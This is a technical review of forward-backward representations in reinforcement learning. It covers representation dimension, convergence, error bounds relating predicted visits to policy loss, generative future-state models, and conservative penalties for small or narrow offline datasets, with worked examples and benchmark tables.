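| 0.9, 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1 |
| −1, 9 | 0 | 9 | 180 | 100 |

In the worst case that Zheng and colleagues construct, r_B is zero everywhere. How much error a small d causes therefore depends on which rewards people choose and on what B learns to represent.

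### The argument for a small d

Touati and Ollivier expect training to keep long-range structure and blur local detail. Their argument uses the eigenvectors of P_π, each of which assigns values to the states so that the expected value after one step of the policy is λ times the current value. If the values vary slowly from state to state, λ is close to 1, because the agent's next state has almost the same value as its current one. The successor measure adds up all future steps, so it multiplies the eigenvector by 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …, or 1/(1−γλ). A model with few coordinates is most accurate when they represent the eigenvectors with the largest multipliers, which are the slowly varying ones.

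A ring of 100 cells shows how strong this preference is. Suppose the agent steps left or right at random and γ = 0.99. The patterns are waves around the ring:

| Full waves around the ring | λ | Multiplier in the successor measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | −1 | 0.5 |

With d = 21, a model can represent the constant pattern and the sine and cosine waves at each frequency up to ten. These 21 patterns account for 99.5% of the successor measure's sum of squared multipliers.

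The remaining 0.5% matters a lot when the reward is in a single cell. Counting from the starting state, an agent that starts in the goal cell spends 7.09 units of time there, and one that starts in an adjacent cell spends 6.15. The model with d = 21 gives 6.17 and 6.02. The difference shrinks from 0.94 to 0.15, so a small additional error could reverse its sign.

Touati and Ollivier saw this kind of blurring in an 11 by 11 grid maze where the agent earned a reward only in the goal cell. With d = 25, the map of predicted values was visibly more blurred than with d = 75, performance was lower, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal. In their robot-arm and Ms. Pac-Man experiments, performance rose with d, and the best setting matched an algorithm trained specifically to reach goals.

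The Ms. Pac-Man experiment is weak evidence that a d far below the threshold is harmless. A d of about 100 was enough there despite the huge number of possible screens, but B takes only the player's position as input, and the player can reach just 148 positions. The successor measure over positions therefore has a rank of at most 148.

The eigenvector argument is also informal, as Touati and Ollivier acknowledge. For a single policy, the best approximation keeps the largest singular values, which follow the eigenvalues in a symmetric case like the ring but not in general. If a policy always walks to the right-hand end of a corridor, one eigenvalue is 1 and all the others are 0, so the eigenvalues do not rank the remaining patterns. FB policies often head straight for a goal like this. The same B must also work for all the policies, and Touati and Ollivier have no rigorous result for that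 case.

### When a small d is enough to act well

Choosing good actions can require far fewer coordinates than predicting visits. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of any size in which the agent can step left, step right or stay. If the ring is drawn as a unit circle in the plane, B(s) can be the position of cell s, and F(s,a,z) the position after taking action a in s. The inner product of F(s,a,z) and B(g) is then the cosine of the angle between the agent's next cell and the goal g, which is largest for the action that brings the agent closest to g. Two coordinates are therefore enough to give the best policy for reaching any given cell.

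However, these numbers cannot be valid predictions of visits, because the product is −1 for a cell on the opposite side of the ring and an agent cannot spend a negative amount of time there. Touati and Ollivier also could not show that training finds such a solution.

Another of their proposals, which keeps the predictions correct, adds a term m̄(s,z,s′) that does not depend on the action, so F and B only have to represent the differences between actions. In the four-state example, the only choice is at M, where "left" gives 10 units in L and "right" gives 10 in R. m̄ can hold the average, 5 units in each, and a single coordinate can add 5 to one and subtract 5 from the other. One coordinate then replaces three, but the model has to learn m̄ as a separate function.

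A small d can even help when the user has only a few samples of the reward. If F and B are exact, a task vector computed from N samples encodes a reward that is zero everywhere except at the sampled states, and the agent pursues exactly that reward. A model with a smaller d smooths the samples. Touati and Ollivier prove a bound in which the loss from estimating the task vector grows with √(d/N), so doubling d requires doubling N to keep this factor the same.

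The two groups' theorems are compatible. Both imply that FB cannot represent some rewards exactly when d is below the threshold, and that no finite d is exact in a continuous space. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the error is irreducible and that FB cannot optimise every reward, while Touati and Ollivier consider a bias towards smooth rewards reasonable when nobody knows the task in advance. Deciding how much the error matters for a given application would require measuring how much of the rewards that users actually specify lies outside the span of B.

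### Why convergence is an open question

Even with a large enough d, training has to find an F that correctly predicts the policies F defines. For a fixed policy, repeated Bellman updates converge to the one correct solution because each is a γ-contraction, meaning it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ.

Zheng and colleagues define the corresponding update for FB, in which the current F determines the next action, and prove that it is not a γ-contraction. Their counterexample is the rotation described earlier, which gives two models with identical predictions but different policies.

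The property can fail even if both models have the same B. In the original coordinates of the four-state example, take z = (0, 1, 1), which rewards L and R equally, and two models with slightly different errors:

| | F(M,left,z) | F(M,right,z) | Choice at M | F(S,go,z) after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (0, 10.01, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | left | (1, 9.009, 0) |
| Model 2 | (0, 10, 0) | (0, 0, 10.01) | right | (1, 0, 9.009) |

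The two models' entries for M differ by at most 0.01, but after the update their predictions for (S,go) differ by about 9 units in both L and R. The value of (S,go) is 9.009 in both models. Q-learning for a single reward avoids the problem, even though its policy also changes during training, because it passes back only the value of the best action. When two actions are nearly tied, choosing one over the other barely changes that value. FB passes back the full list of predicted visits, which can change completely.

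Training can still converge when the contraction fails. If B stays fixed, d is large enough, and each update is exact, the score F(s,a,z)ᵀz follows the ordinary Q-learning update for the reward that z encodes. That update is a contraction, so the scores converge. The policy can then keep switching only if some actions tie for best, as in the table. If each state has a single best action, the policy eventually stops changing, after which F is trained on the successor measure of one fixed policy and converges too.

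This argument does not cover actual training, where B changes along with F, which changes the reward that each z encodes, and where neural networks fit the updates only approximately. Zheng and colleagues state that they rule out only the standard proof, and they suggest the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem or Lyapunov's theory of stability as possible tools for a different one. Because exact representations are never unique, a proof for FB would also have to allow for many possible end points.

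### A test with three states

Zheng and colleagues also trained FB in an environment small enough to calculate every correct answer. It has three states and three actions. From the starting state, one action keeps the agent there, and each of the other two leads to a different absorbing state. Zheng and colleagues set d = 9, the number of state-action pairs, and forced F and B to have full rank, so any errors cannot come from having too few coordinates.

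They also removed bootstrapping. For each sampled z, they calculated the exact successor measure of the current policy and trained F and B to match it. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 512 task vectors per step, and they tested the result on 1,000 other task vectors. For comparison, they used the same optimiser settings to train a model of one fixed policy, which picks actions uniformly at random.

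| Measure | FB | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| squared error in the ratio of successor measure to ρ | 0.04 | at most 10⁻⁷ |
| divergence from the correct policy | 0.01 | at most 10⁻⁷ |
| squared error in the rescale-and-shift test | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the second row, the "correct policy" is the optimal policy for FB and, for the fixed-policy model, the policy that is greedy with respect to the random policy's Q-function. The fixed-policy model reached this accuracy within 40,000 steps, while the FB errors levelled off, though they are not large in absolute terms. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, the 0.04 is a sum over 81 entries, so the typical error is about 0.02 in a ratio that averages 1.

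The rescale-and-shift test checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Multiplying a reward by a positive number ν and adding a constant ξ does not change which policy is best. Every optimal Q-value changes from Q to νQ + ξ if the successor measure totals 1, or to νQ + ξ/(1−γ) in the convention of the four-state example. In that example, doubling the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and adding 3 gives (3, 4, 5), and the value of (S,go) should rise from 9 to 2 × 9 + 3 × 10 = 48. An exact model passes because the agent still turns right and F(S,go,z) is still (1, 0, 9). A trained network receives a different task vector for each reward, so its answers may be inconsistent.

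A model that fails the test has not learned the optimal Q-values, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has learned them. The fixed-policy model passes almost perfectly because its F does not depend on z, even though it predicts the visits of a random policy.

It is less clear that the circular definition caused the FB errors. Zheng and colleagues vary the learning rate in their appendix on confounding effects and find that other values increase the test error, so a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the errors. But the fixed-policy model also learns its matrices directly, whereas FB uses small neural networks, with three layers of 32 units, that have to cover every z. The correct F jumps wherever the best action changes, and a small network would probably fit these jumps imperfectly even if it were given the right policies in advance.

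The training policies were also much more random than the evaluation policies. Zheng and colleagues replaced the choice of the best action with a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score times a factor. The factor was 0.005 in training, as in Touati and Ollivier's original procedure, and 1 in evaluation. If one action scores 10 points more than another, the policy is only 1.05 times as likely to choose it in training, but about 22,000 times as likely in evaluation. With a softmax, multiplying the reward by ν also changes how random the policy is, so its Q-values do not scale exactly with the reward. Even a perfect model of the training policies would therefore fail the rescaling part of the test.

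A cleaner experiment would train the same networks on a fixed list of policies, one for each z, and keep the softmax factor the same throughout. If the errors remained, the circular definition could not be their cause.

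## How prediction error relates to policy performance

Trained FB models always contain some prediction error. Touati and Ollivier prove that the reward a policy loses because of this error is at most proportional to the size of the error. But a policy can be optimal even if the predictions behind it are badly wrong, so a high score on a task doesn't show that the model predicts visits accurately.

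### The guarantee

Let ‖r‖ be the largest absolute value of the reward r. Suppose that for every starting pair (s,a),

E_{s′∼ρ} |F(s,a,z_r)ᵀB(s′) − M^{π_{z_r}}(s,a,s′)/ρ(s′)| ≤ ε.

Then π_{z_r} loses at most 3ε‖r‖/(1−γ) relative to an optimal policy from any starting state. Averaging over ρ converts the ratios back into times, so the left-hand side is the sum over all states of the difference between predicted and actual discounted time in each state. This makes ε an amount of discounted time.

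Touati and Ollivier count visits from the current pair, but the following argument works under either convention:

1. Each unit of wrongly predicted time changes a value by at most ‖r‖. The predicted values of π_{z_r} are therefore within ε‖r‖ of its true values.
2. The true values satisfy the policy's Bellman equation. Putting the predicted values in their place changes the left side by at most ε‖r‖ and the right side by at most γε‖r‖, so the two sides now differ by less than 2ε‖r‖. Since the policy takes the action with the highest predicted value, this is also the Bellman optimality equation.
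3. A mismatch of this size at every step adds up to at most 2ε‖r‖/(1−γ), so the predicted values are at most this far from the optimal ones.
4. By step 1, the policy's true value may differ from its predicted value by another ε‖r‖. The total is at most 3ε‖r‖/(1−γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the bound limits the loss to a fraction 3ε of that range. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 3% of the range. Once ε reaches 1/3, the bound covers the whole range, so every policy satisfies it.

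At γ = 0.98, the total discounted time is 50, so an ε of 1/3 is 0.67% of it. Time the model assigns to the wrong state counts twice in ε, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. The guarantee is therefore empty once the model misplaces a sixth of a unit.

### Why poor coverage undermines it

The theorem requires a small error at every starting pair. Training minimises the average squared error over the pairs in the data, and a small average is a much weaker condition. If the root-mean-square error over the data is e, a pair that makes up a fraction p of the data can have an error of up to e/√p. For (M,right), which is 2% of the data in the four-state example, that is about 7e. For a pair that occurs once in 5 million transitions, it is about 2,200e, and for a pair that never occurs there is no limit. A network that generalises well may do far better than these worst cases,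 but we can't confirm this from the training average alone.

The error must also be small for the particular z_r the user chose. A small average error over randomly drawn task vectors does not guarantee this either.

Touati and Ollivier prove a second version for continuous spaces that takes distance into account. Predicting a visit one centimetre from where it occurs counts as a small error in this version, whereas in the first it is as bad as predicting the visit at the other end of the room. The second version requires the reward to change gradually from state to state, and it still requires a small error at every starting pair.

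### Which errors change the policy

Touati and Ollivier also give a sharper bound, which depends on where the errors are. Let e(s,a) be the true value of (s,a) under π_{z_r} minus the predicted value, and let s₁, s₂, … be the states that an optimal agent would visit next. The loss from the starting pair is at most

Σ_{t≥1} γᵗ E[e(s_t, optimal action) − e(s_t, action of π_{z_r})].

Only errors at states on the optimal path matter here, and only for two actions in each state. If the error is the same for both actions, it cancels out.

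The "jump" example shows how much the two bounds can differ. The model predicted that the agent would spend 14 units in R after a jump, worth 14, but the agent spends 10 in L, worth 5. This makes ε at least 24. With γ = 0.9, the first bound is therefore at least 3 × 24 × 10 = 720, although no policy can lose more than 10. The sharper bound uses the value error, which is 0 for "right" and 5 − 14 = −9 for "jump". It limits the loss from (S,go) to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with an actual loss of 4.5.

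The sharper bound also shows why recordings of an expert can be a poor basis for predictions. The recordings cover the optimal path well but may contain few of the actions that lead away from it. If the model overestimates the value of one of those actions, the policy takes it.

### An optimal policy with impossible predictions

In Touati and Ollivier's ring example, FᵀB is the cosine of the angle between the agent's next cell and the goal. Take eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, with the agent in cell 0 and the goal in cell 2. After its first action, the agent walks to the goal by the shortest route and stays there. With γ = 0.9:

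| First action | Next cell | FᵀB for the goal | Actual discounted time at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| −1 | 7 | −0.71 | 7.29 |

The scores rank the actions correctly, so the policy is optimal, but some scores are negative and so can't be amounts of time. Rescaling doesn't help, because the cosines for all eight cells add up to 0, while the actual times add up to 10. If the data covers the cells equally, ε is about 10 and the guarantee allows a loss of more than 300, although the actual loss is zero.

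Touati and Ollivier show that a forward-backward model can produce optimal policies despite poor predictions in any environment, if the only tasks are to reach single states. B only needs to give each state a different vector. For the task of reaching g, F can then return B(g) for the best action and −B(g) for every other action. The resulting policy reaches g optimally, but the model's score for the best action is the same whether g is one step away or a thousand. This construction doesn't show that trained models usually behave this way.

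Benchmark returns therefore do not measure predictive accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' simplified model predicts only the visits of the behaviour policy, not those of the improved policy it then uses, yet its average zero-shot performance is 24% higher than FB's. A low return doesn't prove that the predictions are bad either, since a weak actor network may choose poor actions whose consequences F predicts correctly.

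### Direct tests

With a simulator, a user can run π_z and compare the outcome with the predictions.

| Test | What it compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | predicted and simulated time in each region, for a given z | a simulator or robot, and repeated runs if outcomes are random | starting pairs and policies outside the sample |
| Own reward | F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r and the discounted return of π_{z_r} | runs and one reward | time in the wrong state, if the rewards there are equal |
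| Other rewards | F(s,a,z)ᵀz_{r′} and the discounted return of π_z on r′ | the same runs and more rewards | whether the visits or the task vector caused an error |
| Bellman error | the two sides of the Bellman equation at recorded pairs | recorded data and the policy's actions | wrong predictions for next actions that the data lacks |

For the first test, the user can stop each run with probability 1−γ after every step. The final states are then distributed according to the successor measure, scaled to a total of 1. FB does not generate future states, but the user can compute its predicted time in any region by weighting the recorded states by F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′).

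The number of runs needed can be a serious obstacle. If the true share of time in a region is 10%, an estimate from 64 stopped runs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.67 points takes about 2,000 runs for each region and starting pair. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a single long run is enough.

Tests of predicted values are easier to run but also easier to pass by accident. If L and R are equally rewarded, a model that predicts 9 units of time in the wrong one still gives the correct value of 9. Testing a second reward, on L alone, would reveal the mistake. Predicted values also have to be compared with discounted returns. At γ = 0.98, the first 34 steps carry half the weight in a Q-value, so a Q-value is not comparable to a benchmark score that weights the rewards of 1,000 steps equally.

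In the "jump" example, the Bellman error is zero at every recorded pair because the model's prediction for (S,go) agrees with its prediction for "jump". Yet the prediction for (S,go) is off by 21.6 units in total, even though this pair makes up a fifth of the data.

A small Bellman error would be enough if it held at every pair, but it would have to be very small because errors accumulate over steps. Even for a fixed policy, guaranteeing ε below 1/3 at γ = 0.98 requires an error below 0.0067 units of time per step.

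### Generative models of future states

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, give the same reason for running simulations: bootstrapped losses are a poor guide to a model's quality. They study geometric horizon models, which generate samples of future states instead of scoring given states. Their version learns to turn random noise gradually into a plausible future state. During training, the target is the recorded next state with probability 1−γ, and otherwise a sample that the model generates for the next state and the policy's action there. Like FB, it therefore bootstraps through an action that may not be in the data.

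The first experiment covers 19 tasks involving a simulated walker, a cheetah, a quadruped, and a point moving through a maze. For each task, Farebrother and colleagues fixed one policy trained for it, then trained the model on 10 million transitions from a separate exploration policy, with γ = 0.99. To test the model, they ran the fixed policy for 1,000 steps from each of 64 starting states, sampled 2,048 visited states per run using discounted weights, and generated the same number of states from the model.

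They compared the two sets by earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one set into the other. They also compared the predicted and actual values of each policy. A second experiment used a single model for a whole family of FB policies. The table shows the results of their strongest method, averaged over the tasks that both experiments include:

| Environment | Distance, one policy | Distance, FB family | Squared value error, one policy | Squared value error, FB family |
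|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.021 | 0.055 | 9 | 43 |
| Walker | 11.9 | 13.4 | 28 | 175 |
| Cheetah | 10.6 | 11.1 | 135 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 14.5 | 14.7 | 142 | 179 |

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. On this scale, the typical value error for the walker is about 5 for a single policy and 13 for the FB family. Two older kinds of generative model had typical errors of 50 or more for single walker policies. The single-policy and FB-family errors are not strictly comparable, because the policies differ and the model for the FB family is larger and was trained for longer.

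The distances have no common scale across environments, and even two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart. A model with a larger distance can also have a smaller value error. Among the models for FB walker policies, one diffusion model's samples were about five times as far from the real visits as another's (104 versus 21), but its squared value error was much lower (180 versus 572). Farebrother and colleagues found that the first model's samples were more diffuse and that the second model's samples looked better on inspection.

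### Choosing policies by FB's own values

Farebrother and colleagues did not measure the distance for FᵀB itself, but they tested FB's values on rewards other than a policy's own. At every step, the agent considered 256 FB policies, including π_{z_r}, and followed the one with the highest predicted value for the current task. If FB were exact, this would make no difference to the return, because no policy has a higher value than π_{z_r}. The experiment then repeated the selection with values from the generative model. The average returns below are for candidates drawn from FB's training distribution:

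| Environment | π_{z_r} alone | Selection by FB values | Selection by the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 472 | −18 | 801 |
| Walker | 527 | 39 | 628 |
| Cheetah | 479 | 270 | 694 |
| Quadruped | 627 | 646 | 696 |

Both selections used the same FB policies, so the policies cannot explain the difference. On the walker, the agent used FB's values to choose policies that earned almost no reward. Restricting the candidates to small changes of z_r did not help there (38), but it reduced the drop in performance in the maze (241) and on the cheetah (401). Even the small gain on the quadruped is evidence of error, because selection could not have improved performance if the model were exact.

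These figures don't measure the average error of FB's predictions. Picking the best of 256 estimates favours overestimated ones, so a few large errors can ruin the result. FB also had to compress each reward into 50 or 100 numbers, while the generative model used the reward itself, so some of the loss in performance may come from the task vector rather than the predicted visits. But Bagatella and colleagues also got better results when they replaced FᵀB with a separate generative model.

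### Better predictions without better planning

In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and performance separately. They trained generative models of goal-reaching policies for a four-legged robot in mazes and a robot arm that moves cubes. A planner used the models' predictions to choose sequences of these policies. To test accuracy, they picked 256 random state-goal pairs, ran the policy 64 times from each, and compared the visited states with generated ones at γ = 0.995.

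Farebrother and colleagues tested an extra training term that makes predictions over short and long horizons agree. In the largest maze, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 7.29 to 5.25 (28%) for one kind of policy and from 6.77 to 5.74 for another, and fewer of the generated paths led through walls. But planning success improved by only 5% on average in relative terms, because the less accurate model was already good enough to rank the options. They explain that the planner looks 50 to 100 steps ahead, whereas the term helps most beyond 200 steps.

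The same experiments show that a policy with a low success rate can still be predictable enough to be useful. On its own, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions solved 15% of the two-cube tasks. When the planner chose a sequence of subgoals for it, it solved 97%.

### Few tests on poorly covered policies

Neither study groups its policies by how well the data covers them. Farebrother and colleagues (2025) used data from a policy that seeks out unfamiliar states, which probably gives broader coverage than most practical datasets. The 2026 study trained its goal-reaching policies and predictive models on the same recordings. An average over such policies could hide large errors for the few that depend on rare actions.

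*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier case. Its model predicts the future of the mixture of behaviour policies, and the training targets use only the next action in the data. The model can predict trajectories that no single recording contains by joining the start of one recording to the end of another, but every action in them is a recorded one. Using the predicted states as extra training goals raised the average success rate of imitation policies in navigation tasks from 31% to 79%. This improvement in control does not show how accurate the model would be for a policy that takes unrecorded actions.

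There is little direct evidence on policies the data barely covers. Zheng and colleagues compared FB with exact answers in a three-state experiment, but they supplied the correct successor measures during training, so no predictions depended on missing data. Jeen and colleagues compared predicted values with returns on narrow data, which tests the reward-weighted total of the predicted visits but not the visits themselves. Liu and colleagues varied the share of data from the target policy. Combining their experiment with the rollout tests described above, and repeating it for many values of z, would show how quickly the predicted visits become unreliable as coverage falls.

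## Small and narrow datasets: measured failures and pessimistic training

FB's early results came from data that suited it. Touati and colleagues used ExORL, a benchmark whose datasets come from agents that explore without a task reward. They trained FB on three such datasets per environment, each from a different exploration method, and tested it on 13 tasks: reaching goals in a maze, and four tasks each for a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

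On average, FB reached 81% of the score of offline TD3, a single-task algorithm that learned from the same recordings with the task's rewards added. It reached 85% on the best dataset, which came from RND, a method that steers an agent towards situations its prediction models get wrong.

These percentages don't show the losses from poor coverage, because the baseline has the same gaps in its data. If the data contain no route to a goal, both methods fail. With one of the three datasets, offline TD3 did poorly on every quadruped task. When *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* later tested FB on quadruped data collected with the same exploration method, FB scored 222 out of 1,000, against 671 with RND data. Jeen and colleagues cut three ExORL datasets to 100,000 transitions each, and FB's score fell from 256 to 99. FB still reached 80% of offline TD3's score on the small datasets.

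Touati and colleagues also warn that FB cannot cover tasks that require actions very different from the recorded ones.

### Values rise while returns stay low

Most real recordings come from controllers that were not designed to explore, so they are smaller and less varied than ExORL's. To test how this affects FB's predictions, Jeen and colleagues trained FB in a maze on RND data and on data from an agent that acted at random, varying the number of transitions. The predicted values rose as the data became smaller or less varied, while the returns of the resulting policies stayed low. The values are discounted and the returns are not, so the comparison shows the direction of the error but not its size.

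Jeen and colleagues trace the overestimation to unrecorded next actions in the training target. To examine this cause, they ran a second maze experiment with every leftward action removed from the RND data. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the remaining data contains what it needs to reach either of two goals. FB still reached neither, even in its best run after a million training steps. It overestimated the leftward actions, so they looked better than a good route in the data, as "jump" did in the four-state example.

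### A penalty on values

Jeen and colleagues adapted a remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning a single task offline. It adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the model prefers and raises the values of recorded ones. Let μ be a policy that searches for actions with high predicted values. For a given z, the penalty starts from the gap

E_{s∼data, a∼μ}[F(s,a,z)ᵀz] − E_{(s,a)∼data}[F(s,a,z)ᵀz].

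If μ always took the single best action, the penalty would act on only one action per state. CQL therefore gives μ a bonus for entropy. As in soft FB, each action then has a probability proportional to exp(F(s,a,z)ᵀz), and the largest possible total of expected value and entropy is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. The training loss becomes

L_FB + α · E[log Σ_a exp(F(s,a,z)ᵀz) − F(s,a_data,z)ᵀz],

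where a_data is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. CQL applies this to one reward, but here the average also runs over the task vectors drawn in training. Jeen and colleagues call the result value-conservative FB.

The slope of the penalty with respect to an action's value is simple: it is the probability of the action under μ minus its share of the data in that state. The penalty thus lowers an action that the model prefers more often than the recorded agent took it, and raises the others. In the four-state example with z = (0, 0.5, 1), the overestimated "jump" gives these numbers at M:

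| Action | Predicted value | Probability under μ | Share of the data | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | raises the value |
| right | 10 | 0.018 | 0.1 | raises the value |
| jump | 14 | 0.982 | 0 | lowers the value |

The FB loss pulls the values of "left" and "right" back towards their training targets. It has no term for "jump", so the value of "jump" falls until μ rarely picks it.

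The learner can't sum over all actions when they are continuous, so Jeen and colleagues estimate the sum from a few random actions and a few from the actor. More samples generally improved performance, but training with the penalty already takes about 12 hours per environment, compared with 4 for ordinary FB.

### A penalty on predicted visits

Their other variant, measure-conservative FB, replaces the value F(s,a,z)ᵀz in the penalty with the prediction F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺) for a random recorded state s⁺:

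L_FB + α · E[log Σ_a exp(F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺)) − F(s,a_data,z)ᵀB(s⁺)].

This lowers the model's predictions of the time spent in each state after an unrecorded action. Jeen and colleagues explain informally that if the data doesn't show where an action leads, we should assume it probably leads to none of the states. This assumption can't be literally true, because the times across all states must add up to 1/(1−γ).

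The argument for this variant also assumes that rewards are not negative, because with negative rewards, predicting fewer visits can raise a value. Suppose L has a reward of −0.5 and R a reward of −1. Turning left is then worth −5 and turning right −10. If the penalty shrinks the predicted visits after "jump" to almost zero, "jump" gets a value near 0, the highest of the three. A user can avoid this by adding a constant to the reward, but the random task vectors drawn in training encode rewards of both signs.

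### What the penalties gained

For the main comparison, Jeen and colleagues used 100,000 transitions from each of three sources: RND, an agent that learns a set of distinct skills (DIAYN), and an agent that acts at random. They tested 17 tasks with a walker, a quadruped, a maze and a robot arm, using five seeds. They also trained on the full datasets, with three seeds. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results:

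| Training data | FB | Measure penalty | Value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions, all sources | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets, all sources | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full RND | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full DIAYN | 269 | 283 | 280 |
| Full random | 111 | 133 | 131 |

On the small datasets, the value penalty raised the score by 49% and the measure penalty by 37%. (The paper's running text lists the two gains in the opposite order.) The advantage shrank as Jeen and colleagues increased the RND data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. This fits their explanation, since a larger dataset from the same explorer is more likely to contain the actions the policy chooses.

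The gains were largest on the small RND dataset, where the value penalty reached 2.5 times FB's score and the measure penalty 1.8 times. On the small random dataset, nearly all methods did poorly. The penalties seem to help most when the data contains good actions that FB fails to select. For one maze goal in the small RND dataset, FB scored 0, the measure penalty 384 and the value penalty 479. For another goal, all three methods and every single-task baseline scored 0. Training on the full RND dataset did not help any of the FB variants on that goal either.

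Both variants also beat CQL, which scored 128 on the small datasets even though it trained on each task's reward. Jeen and colleagues call this result surprising, but the comparison isn't entirely even, because CQL used a fixed penalty weight of 0.01 while the FB variants adjusted theirs during training. Jeen and colleagues had found fixed weights unreliable for their own methods.

They conclude that the penalties do no harm on large, varied datasets, which holds for the overall scores but not for every environment. With the full DIAYN data, the average of the five quadruped tasks falls from 544 for FB to 266 with the value penalty, but is 547 with the measure penalty. With the full RND data, the value penalty lowers it from 656 to 579. Higher maze scores offset these losses in the overall scores. The individual scores are uncertain with three seeds, but the value penalty lowers the quadruped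 average on all three full datasets.

### Which tasks the penalty should cover

Jeen and colleagues suspected that the value penalty did better than the measure penalty on small datasets because of the task vectors each one uses. The value penalty lowers F(s,a,z)ᵀz for z drawn from the whole training distribution. The measure penalty replaces the second z with B(s⁺), so it depends more on the recorded states, which in a small dataset may represent few of the tasks a user might set.

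To test this, they built a third variant that applies the value penalty only to goal-reaching tasks, with z = B(s) for recorded states s. It scored 108, against 136 for the measure penalty and 148 for the value penalty. This order matches their hypothesis, but the problem with negative rewards may also have lowered the measure penalty's score, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

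In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, taking task vectors from recorded trajectories instead of drawing them at random raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because those vectors determine which tasks the policy practises, and each one summarises a stretch of recorded behaviour rather than a single goal state. It may well be best to practise tasks that are achievable in the environment while still penalising overestimates for every task.

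### A rerun with smaller gains

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* retrained both variants with Jeen and colleagues' published code. It used the walker, quadruped and robot arm but no maze, and four exploration datasets, two of which Jeen and colleagues had not used. Averaging its scores over the three environments for each dataset of 100,000 transitions gives:

| Source of the data | FB | Measure penalty | Value penalty |
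|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 149 | 141 | 197 |
| APS | 244 | 245 | 260 |
| Proto | 210 | 238 | 212 |
| DIAYN | 171 | 167 | 172 |
| Average | 193 | 198 | 211 |

In the rerun, the value penalty raises the average by 9% and the measure penalty raises it by 2%. In the original experiments, the corresponding gains were 31% and 20%, measured by ordinary rather than interquartile means. Many of the differences in the rerun are smaller than the variation between seeds. For example, FB scored 176 on the quadruped with RND data, with a standard deviation of 123.

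The two sets of experiments agree better where they overlap. For the walker with 100,000 RND transitions, the value penalty raised the average score from 252 to 394 in the original and from 264 to 350 in the rerun. The rerun's smaller overall gain is therefore probably due in large part to the choice of environments and datasets. The original included the maze, where FB often scored 0 and the penalties sometimes prevented this.

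On the full datasets, the rerun gave overall scores of 366 for FB, 368 with the measure penalty and 341 with the value penalty. The value penalty again lowered the quadruped's score, this time on all four datasets, though by very little on one. For broad data, three times the training time therefore brings almost no improvement.

### Narrow data and the strength of the penalty

A dataset can be large and still contain little variety. D4RL, another benchmark, includes recordings of agents that were learning or had learned one task. Jeen and colleagues used three datasets for each of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, whose task is to move forward. The "medium" data comes from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" contains everything the agent recorded up to that point, and "medium-expert" is half expert and half weaker behaviour.

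| Dataset | FB | Measure penalty | Value penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3 | 32 | 39 | 36 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7 | 20 | 31 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 3 | 24 | 27 | 43 |
| Walker2D, medium | 7 | 36 | 42 | 70 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 12 | 22 | 20 | 13 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 3 | 74 | 82 | 102 |
| All | 5 | 28 | 34 | 48 |

FB reaches only about 10% of CQL's score, even though the test task is the one the recorded agents were pursuing. On Walker2D's medium-expert data, FB still scores only 3, although half of the recordings come from an expert. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* likewise attributes FB's failure on D4RL to policy training that ignores the limits of offline data. The measure penalty multiplies FB's overall score by 5.6 and the value penalty multiplies it by 6.8,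 but both versions still score below CQL.

Jeen and colleagues believe that narrow data calls for a more careful choice of α. In the four-state example, suppose the penalty has already pushed "jump" far below the other actions. The model still scores "right" at 10 and "left" at 5, so μ gives "right" a probability of 99%, although it makes up only 10% of the data at M. The penalty therefore lowers "right" and raises "left". A large enough α will make the policy turn left, imitating the recorded majority, while one that is too small will let it jump. This problem can easily arise with narrow data, because the best recorded action may be rare.

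Jeen and colleagues adjust α automatically by setting a budget τ for the gap between the values of preferred and recorded actions. α grows while the gap exceeds τ and otherwise shrinks towards zero. This replaces the difficulty of choosing α with that of choosing τ, which they set to 50 for ExORL and 45 for D4RL. Because τ is an amount of predicted value, a suitable setting depends on the scale of the rewards and the discount factor. They also test how performance changes with τ on Walker2D's medium-expert data.

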